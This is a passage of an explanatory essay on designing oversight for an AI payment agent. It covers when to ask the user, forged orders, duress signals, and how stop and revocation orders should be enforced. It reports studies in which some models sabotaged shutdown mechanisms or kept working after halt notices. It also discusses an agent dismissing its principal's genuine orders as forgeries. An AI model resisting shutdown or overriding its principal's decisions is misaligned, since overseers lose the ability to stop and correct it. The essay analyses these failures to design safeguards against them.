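If only one value changes at a time, asking stops being the cheapest choice when *m* rises above about 57%, *u* above about 22% or *D* above about $4,400. The cost of the interruption matters much less. Mara would have to put it at about $240 before the agent should pay without asking her.

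The 5% for *m* may be optimistic. The 86% is the rate at which testers approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. Yan's participants approved between 40% and 67% of the actions that went beyond their requests, depending on the permission system. Neither figure measures how often people approve forged orders. Yan's extra actions, for example, included a $12 travel insurance policy, which someone might be happy to accept.

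Yan's study is a closer comparison for *u*. Participants who had to decide on every action blocked 5.9% of the actions their task required. They were all present and paying attention, so 10% seems reasonable for Mara on a normal day but much too low when she is on a plane.

The two error rates also limit how useful a question can be. Even if asking has no drawback of its own, it can be the best choice only when *m* + *u* is less than 1. Otherwise Mara's answers are no better than random ones. With error rates of 86% and 10%, they are only slightly better, so the range where asking is best almost disappears.

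"Act" in the table means paying a stranger $48,000 based on an unsigned email, and I don't think Mara's agent should do it. The formula treats a 1% chance of losing $48,000 as equal to a certain loss of $480. A small company that couldn't survive losing $48,000 should set *L* well above that amount.

The formula also treats *p* as fixed, but fraudsters adapt to the rules. For instance, if the agent pays without asking while Mara is flying, they can time their orders for her flights. If orders sent during her flights became three times as likely to be forged, *p* would be about 2.9% and asking would again be cheaper, even if half her genuine orders failed.

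The better response to a high *m* or *u* is to improve how the agent asks, using the fuller prompts and spare keys described earlier.

### Between acting and refusing

The agent can often carry out part of an instruction. Horvitz recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly when the user's goal is unclear. If LookOut couldn't identify the day an email referred to, it opened the calendar at the right week and let the user choose.

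**Drafts.** If the agent only fills in the payment form for Mara to sign, a forged order moves no money, so *L* is close to zero and the agent doesn't need to ask first.

Waiting for an answer does no harm until something depends on the payment. Mara might miss half the questions about her own orders if she has ten minutes to answer at 3 a.m., but only 10% if she has until 4 p.m. With *p* at 0.96%, the longer wait cuts the expected cost of asking from about $1,015 to $223.

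The agent can use that time to look for evidence itself, for instance by checking the mailbox's access log for an intruder. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) calculates how long an agent should search before it asks a person. In its example, the agent asks at once if the penalty for asking is 1.5 units or less, after three failed searches if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. By that logic, Mara's agent should ask straight away during her working day but spend a few minutes searching before it wakes her.

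**Part payments.** If Mara's signed limits allow it, the agent could pay a $5,000 deposit now and ask her about the other $43,000. If the deposit reduces the damage from a missed answer from $2,000 to $500, the expected cost when *p* is 0.96% is about $120, compared with $223 for asking alone. This is the cheapest option so far, but only while *p* is below about 3%. Above that, the expected loss from paying a fraudster outweighs the benefit.

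**Reversible steps.** The agent can go ahead with something it can undo, such as reserving cargo space with free cancellation. Yan suggests giving the user a short countdown in which to cancel such actions. A countdown wouldn't suit a bank transfer, which must not go ahead without the user's approval.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that makes a coding agent's changes reversible. The agent can change files freely, but YoloFS keeps the changes separate from the originals until the user accepts them. It also saves a snapshot after each command so the agent can go back. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less.

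YoloFS still asks for permission before an agent opens sensitive files, because reading a secret can't be undone. Much of what Mara's agent does can't be undone either. It can delete a draft, but it can't take back an email that tells a stranger which suppliers she uses. Before treating a step as reversible, the agent has to consider what other people will see or do as a result.

### When the probabilities are guesses

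The obvious objection is that nobody knows *p*. The figure of one forged request in 100 is invented, and official fraud rates for payments in general are far lower. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026) reports fraud in about one payment in 10,000. In France, the Observatory for the Security of Payment Means found fraud in 0.0016% of credit transfers in 2023, or about one in 60,000.

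At those rates, Mara's agent should pay without asking. But these are averages over all payments, and unsigned, urgent requests to pay somebody new must be riskier. It is unclear whether as many as one in 100 of them are forged, but Mara doesn't need a precise estimate. Her agent should ask if *p* is anywhere between 0.44% and 43%, so an estimate of 1% would lead to the right decision even if it were double the true value or one-fortieth of it.

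Horvitz notes that users can also set the two thresholds directly, without calculating anything, but that their choice still implies a view of how bad each kind of mistake would be. Thresholds chosen this way can differ widely from those implied by people's own estimates of harm. De Rooij and colleagues reviewed studies that asked doctors how likely tuberculosis had to be before they would treat it. Most answered between 20% and 50%, while calculations from the harms of the disease and its treatment gave about 2% to 3%. The calculations gave similar results with the doctors' own estimates of those harms as with published ones, so the gap seems to arise when people combine the figures in their heads.

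Many of the doctors seemed to consider it worse to cause harm by treating someone than to allow harm by doing nothing, so they may not simply have been wrong. Mara may likewise feel worse about her agent paying a thief than about it losing a shipment through caution. If so, she can raise *L*.

A more serious problem is that the rule considers one request at a time. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar approach, in which an agent asks only if the expected benefit of the answer outweighs the burden on the user. This approach matched or beat the best hand-tuned confidence thresholds in four kinds of task, including medical diagnosis and flight booking.

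*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) compared a rule of this kind with a fixed budget of questions per session. For the same burden on the user, the budget earned 3.0 to 4.2 more points of reward. The test covered only three OpenAI models and didn't use the setting the original rule was designed for, so it doesn't show that budgets are always better. But they might be, because each question makes people a little less attentive to the next, and a rule with a fixed *c* and *m* doesn't account for that. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) also warns that a fixed probability threshold isn't generally the best choice when other features of the decision vary. Mara could combine the two approaches by using the rule to rank her agent's questions and a weekly budget to limit how many it asks.

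She can also replace some of the guesses with measurements. Her agent can count how many of her genuine orders fail after a question, which gives a fair estimate of *u* within a few months. Measuring *m* is harder because real forgeries are rare, but she could have a colleague send occasional fake orders that the gateway will never pay. If she caught all of the first 20 fakes, *m* could still be as high as 14%. Even at 14%, the point at which her agent should ask would rise only from 0.44% to 0.49%.

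## Genuine instructions that look wrong, and orders to stop

Suppose Mara reads the question about the $48,000 payment on her phone and signs for it. The gateway checks her signature against the amount and the account, and they match. The signature would be just as valid if she were drunk, feverish, furious with her old supplier or sitting next to someone who had threatened her, or if she changed her mind an hour later.

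### Major Hering's question

In late 1973, Major Harold Hering of the US Air Force, who was training to launch nuclear missiles, asked how an officer in a bunker could know that a launch order from the president was "legal, considered, and sane". This wording comes from *The President and the Bomb, Part III* (2017) by the historian Alex Wellerstein, who helped a radio programme establish what Hering had asked. People usually quote a shorter version of the question, about only the president's sanity.

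The Air Force removed Hering from the course and told him that the answer was beyond his "need to know". He replied that he did need to know, "because I am a human being", according to Slate (2011). After two years of appeals, he had to leave the Air Force. He said he wanted to be sure that an order was lawful because his oath bound him to carry out lawful orders, and he had never announced that he would disobey.

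The launch procedure could not give him that assurance. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president identifies himself with codes from a card he carries, then transmits the order. Military leaders can advise him but can't overrule him. Wiese explains in *The myth of the big red button* that at the other end of the chain of command, a launch takes votes from two separate crews. The Air Force also monitors the mental fitness of everyone with access to the weapons. Wellerstein could find no such check on the president.

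The codes are evidence of possession, like Mara's key, and people lose them. After a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in 1981, the hospital threw away his clothes with the code card inside, and the FBI later recovered it from the rubbish, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*. Even a perfect code would not have answered Hering's question, because codes help only against unauthorized launches. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that past reforms tried to prevent such launches, while current proposals try to prevent an unwise first strike.

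### "This cannot be you"

Suppose Mara's agent has good reason to think the payment she signed is a mistake. It could block the payment by arguing that the real Mara would never order it, so the order must be a forgery.

The evidence rarely supports that conclusion. On the earlier figures, one such request in 100 is forged, 2% of forgers can use Mara's key, and she signs 95% of her payment orders. A valid signature then cuts the chance of forgery to about 1 in 4,700. If foolish orders are ten times as common among forgeries as among her own, this order's foolishness raises the chance to about 1 in 470, so the agent can still be nearly certain the mistake is Mara's. Odd content matters much more in an unsigned email, where little else distinguishes her from an impostor.

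If an agent doubts that an order came from Mara because it disagrees with the order, she also has no way to convince it otherwise. She could sign again, use her spare key or appear in person, and the agent would still conclude that "the real Mara" would never give that order.

An agent could use the same excuse to ignore orders to stop. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, describes tests in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their task in up to 97% of runs. Perez cautions that such tests are stylised and do not show how common the behaviour is in ordinary use. Still, an agent with that tendency could dismiss any stop order as something its real principal would not want.

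A milder version of the argument is that Mara "isn't herself tonight". That may be true, but it is a claim about her judgment and needs evidence about her judgment. To separate this from doubt about her identity, the agent can ask whether it would accept the same proof of identity for an order it agreed with. If so, it should accept the proof here and give its real reason for hesitating.

### Questioning an order openly

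An agent still shouldn't carry out everything Mara signs. It should decline an order that is illegal or would seriously harm someone else, and question one that looks like a damaging mistake. In either case it should state its actual objection, such as "Your signature is valid, but this account belongs to a company on a sanctions list," so that she can check or dispute it. If it said "I can't confirm your identity" instead, she would go and replace a key that works.

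Under military law, officers must follow orders that are legal and come from a competent authority. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal. Mara's agent could similarly object once, suggest an alternative such as a smaller deposit, and then follow her decision if the matter is hers to decide.

One objection is that debating orders makes a system unreliable. According to Wiese, the Air Force's screening also removes people who might not turn their keys when ordered to. The official argument, Slate reports, is that open debate in launch centres would weaken deterrence. Wellerstein replies that nobody should count on disobedience as a safeguard, because that means hoping the system will break in a convenient way. He expects officers to find some way around an "obviously bonkers" order, but worries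 more about a rash one that arrives correctly formatted.

Mara's agent faces the same difficulty. It has little evidence of her condition, and that evidence is easy to misread. Typing errors at 3 a.m. are normal for her, and someone who is being threatened may type perfectly. Wellerstein points out that people with a mental illness can be "remarkably lucid". An agent that tried to diagnose Mara from her messages would often insult her and rarely protect her. She would do better to choose safeguards in advance that depend on what the order does or on a signal she controls.

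### Safeguards to choose in advance

| Safeguard | What Mara might arrange | Who can override it | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | A first payment above $25,000 waits 24 hours | Mara and her business partner, if both sign | A rival who knows about the delay buys the goods first |
| Second approver | Her partner must also sign payments above $40,000 | Nobody on the day; Mara can replace him with a week's notice | He blocks a payment to win an unrelated argument |
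| Trusted contact | The agent may ask her sister to check on her | Mara, who can go ahead regardless | A controlling relative uses the alerts to watch her |
| Duress signal | A second PIN appears to work but holds the money and alerts her partner | Mara, in person, once she is safe | An attacker who knows about it demands both PINs |
| Ulysses contract | The gateway refuses certain orders even if she signs them | Only the people named in the contract, or nobody until it expires | Someone tricks her into locking up her own money |

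A waiting period works well against anger and drunkenness, because both pass. It helps less against a long illness or a blackmailer who can keep up the pressure for a day. It also has to fit the real deadline. A president might have less than ten minutes to decide if missiles were on their way, so the US system leaves no room for a long delay. Some analysts argue, though, that a president considering a first strike would have time to consult Congress. Mara's deadlines vary too, and a seller can invent one, so she should base the wait on the size and type of payment and not let a claim of urgency in the order shorten it.

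According to Slate, James Schlesinger, Nixon's defence secretary, tried to make himself a second approver by telling commanders to check with him before they carried out any "unusual orders" from the president. But Wellerstein concludes, from a 2015 Air Force document and an interview with a former defence secretary, that the defence secretary is not in the nuclear chain of command. If so, an officer who waited for Schlesinger's approval would have been relying on a man with no formal power to withhold it. If Mara wants her partner to have a veto, she has to put it in the gateway's rules while everyone is calm. The rules should let him block payments but not redirect them.

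A trusted contact has less power than an approver. As a trusted contact, Mara's sister can call Mara to find out whether she is ill, but can't approve or stop anything. The agent should tell the sister only that it would be good to call Mara, because the payment details are none of the sister's business.

A duress signal lets the person under threat alert the gateway herself by entering a different PIN. The phone shows its usual "payment accepted for processing" screen whichever PIN she enters. The gateway stores the record of which PIN means danger, and that record, like her key, has to stay where the language model can't read it. Mara has to decide beforehand whether the gateway should hold all the money or release a small amount, because an attacker who waits for the transfer to arrive may turn violent if it doesn't.

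Most duress alarms would probably be false. If someone coerces Mara once in 100,000 signatures, and she enters the duress PIN by accident once in 1,000, only about one alarm in 100 is real. Her partner's first response should therefore be a discreet call with an agreed question. Choosing two PINs that look nothing alike would also reduce accidental alarms.

### Binding one's later self

Ulysses contracts take their name from the Greek hero who wanted to hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them. He had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore any order to release him until the ship had passed. Mara's version might read: "During the trade fair, don't pay any new supplier more than $50,000, even if I sign for it."

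This creates a conflict between two genuine instructions. The later one normally takes precedence, because people are entitled to change their minds and Mara often does. A Ulysses contract reverses that rule for one kind of order. The argument for it is that Mara knows how a sales hall and three glasses of wine affect her judgment. But she may know more when she gives the later order, for example if she inspected the fabric that afternoon and found the best price in ten years.

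Mara is as much herself when she gives the later order as when she agreed to the contract, so the contract's authority has to come from her earlier consent. It should bind her only as far as she clearly agreed. That means it should cover a narrow class of orders, expire on a set date and include a way out, such as her partner's signature or a request that takes effect after 24 hours. The way out matters most when the contract would block an order she is right to give.

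A thief who has her key for five minutes could also sign a contract like this to freeze her account for a month, then demand money to help her undo it. A new contract should therefore take effect only after a day's notice to all her devices, during which she can cancel it. No contract should take away her power to stop the agent.

### Why a stop order needs less proof

The agent should act on weaker evidence for an order to pause, revoke or narrow than for an order to spend or delete. Mara can undo most pauses with a tap, but she may never recover a payment to a fraudster.

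Let *q* be the probability that a stop order is genuine, *H* the harm of ignoring a genuine one and *W* the harm of obeying a false one. Obeying is better when:

- *q* > *W* / (*W* + *H*)

Suppose that ignoring a genuine stop would leave Mara with $20,000 worth of fabric she no longer wants.

| What a false stop would cause | *W* | Obey if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|
| A short delay | $100 | 0.5% |
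| A missed deposit | $2,000 | 9% |
| The loss of all the agent's records | $1,000,000 | 98% |

The agent can risk a short delay on slight evidence because a mistaken delay does little harm, but it needs near certainty before it erases records. The word "stop" in an order isn't enough to justify the lower standard.

Mara's changeability helps her here because it makes an unsigned cancellation more likely to be genuine. If she sends 20 a year and an impostor sends one, *q* is about 95%, which justifies risking a missed deposit but not the loss of the records. If she cancelled only once a year and the impostor still sent one, *q* would be 50%.

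Safety regulators apply the same asymmetry. Perez describes how the US aviation authority grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, within days of a second crash and before anyone had established the cause. The planes could return only after specified repairs, including new software. An escalator's stop button works for anyone who presses it. But the asymmetry depends on how much harm stopping would do. In the American missile force, several launch centres can override one that tries to block an authorized launch, because the designers considered a failure to launch a disaster too.

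When two orders in Mara's name conflict and the agent can't tell which is later or whether both are hers, it can do what both allow. If a signed order is for a $48,000 payment and an unsigned one is for only $30,000, the agent can pay $30,000 and hold the rest until she answers.

### Making the agent stop

An agent that accepts a stop order may still not stop. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) gave agents a routine server check and, after their first or second command, sent them a notice to halt. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, kept going in all 40 runs and issued about 2.5 more commands on average. They never mentioned the notice when it appeared in a command's output, but when it appeared in the conversation, they acknowledged it every time and still finished the job. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of runs, and newer models may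 do better.

Software around the model was far more reliable. A program that ended the run when it detected the notice succeeded in all 120 attempts, across six models. So in Mara's case, the gateway should enforce the stop. Once the gateway suspends a grant, the agent can't use that grant to pay, whatever the model writes next.

However, Munirathinam's program reacted to a line of text, so anyone who could insert that line into a command's output could stop the agent. This is tolerable if the agent only pauses, but it gives an impostor a new way to cause harm.

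### False stop orders

A rival could make Mara lose one shipment after another, without stealing anything, by emailing "hold all payments" an hour before each of her deposits is due. Railways have long had a similar problem with false passenger alarms. Perez cites a British operator that recorded 219 malicious uses in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay. Fines deter some passengers, but they won't deter an anonymous stranger who has stolen a password.

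If the rival sends 400 false stops a year against Mara's 20 genuine ones, *q* in the formula falls to about 5%, which still justifies a short delay but no longer a missed deposit. So when an unsigned stop arrives, the agent should briefly pause the payment and ask Mara on her phone whether the stop is genuine. Once she has rejected one as false, the agent should only notify her of further unsigned stops from the same channel. Modern trains use a similar compromise. An alarm pulled at a platform applies the brakes, but between stations it alerts the driver, who decides where to stop.

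Ignoring repeated alarms is risky because the next one may be real. Mara could keep a separate stop code that can pause payments but never make or release them, and give copies to her partner and assistant. A thief who found the code could interrupt her payments but couldn't use it to steal money, and she could replace it. A stop order signed by Mara herself should always work, however many false ones came before it.

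She also needs a rule for when she doesn't answer. In 1898, a driver on Britain's Metropolitan Railway who heard a warning charge explode on the track and saw no further signal had to treat the lack of one as a danger signal. A similar rule suits payments to new suppliers, which would be held until she answers. For wages or an insurance premium, she might prefer the payment to go ahead unless someone with a key or the stop code objects.

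Some orders that sound like stops, such as "stop the fraud alerts" and "revoke my partner's veto", remove a protection and so widen what an impostor can do. The gateway should judge an order by what the agent could do afterwards. If that includes anything it couldn't do before, the order needs the same proof as a new grant of permission.

### Pausing without erasing

A reversible pause blocks new actions but keeps the agent's memory, keys, logs and queue of work, while an erasing shutdown destroys some of them. In the *Agents of Chaos* tests, someone posing as "Chris" asked the agent Ash for a shutdown and got an erasing one. If Ash had only paused, its owner could have restarted it with nothing lost. When an unsigned message tells an agent to stop and delete its files, the agent should stop but keep the files until it receives a signed instruction to delete them.

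Even a pause can do damage if it interrupts a job at the wrong point. In 2013, an engineer parked an oil train for the night above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic, with too few hand brakes set to hold it. When a locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, following the railway's instructions. That left no engine running to supply the air brakes, so the pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died.

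If Mara's agent stops after paying for a refrigerated shipment but before booking the truck to collect it, the goods could spoil. Munirathinam's proposed standard allows a halted agent to take the smallest step needed to leave things in a safe state, which here might mean asking the warehouse to keep the goods cold for another day. Mara should list such steps beforehand, because the agent could otherwise use safety as an excuse to finish the job.

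Stopping an agent doesn't stop work it has already handed to other systems. If the agent has scheduled a transfer at the bank, the gateway has to cancel the transfer there.

### A grant, a revocation and a restoration

Suppose the trade fair has begun, and Mara uses her signed grant for new suppliers.

| Time | What arrives | What the gateway does |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9 a.m. | A signed 48-hour grant for payments of up to $50,000 to new suppliers | Activates the grant until Wednesday at 9 a.m. |
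| Tuesday, noon | A signed order to pay Northgate Textiles $48,000 by 5 p.m. | Schedules the payment for 4 p.m. |
| Tuesday, 1 p.m. | An unsigned email from Mara's address revoking the grant | Suspends the grant, holds the payment and asks Mara on her phone |
| Tuesday, 2:30 p.m. | A signed message restoring the grant | Reactivates the grant and asks whether to release the payment |
| Tuesday, 2:35 p.m. | Mara's signed release | Sends the money at 4 p.m. |

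The gateway doesn't need to verify who wrote the 1 p.m. email before pausing the payment. If Mara wrote it after an argument with the supplier, the pause gave her time to calm down. If an impostor wrote it, he put a 90-minute hold on a payment that wasn't due to go out until 4 p.m.

The unsigned email suspends the grant but doesn't cancel it, so Mara can restore it without drafting the terms again. A signed revocation would end the grant for good, and she would have to sign a new grant. The restoration has to name the suspension it lifts. Monday's signature is still valid on Tuesday, so if the gateway checked only for a valid grant, anyone with a copy of the grant could undo the suspension by presenting it again. Restoring the grant also shouldn't restart the 48 hours or reset the total already spent.

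If the 2:30 message had been unsigned, the grant would have stayed suspended. Someone who controls only Mara's mailbox can therefore stop her payments for a while but can't restart them. If she had been on a plane all afternoon, the deposit would have been late, at a cost of perhaps $2,000. If someone had forced her to sign the restoration, she could have entered her duress PIN. Her phone would then have shown the grant as active again while the gateway held the $48,000.
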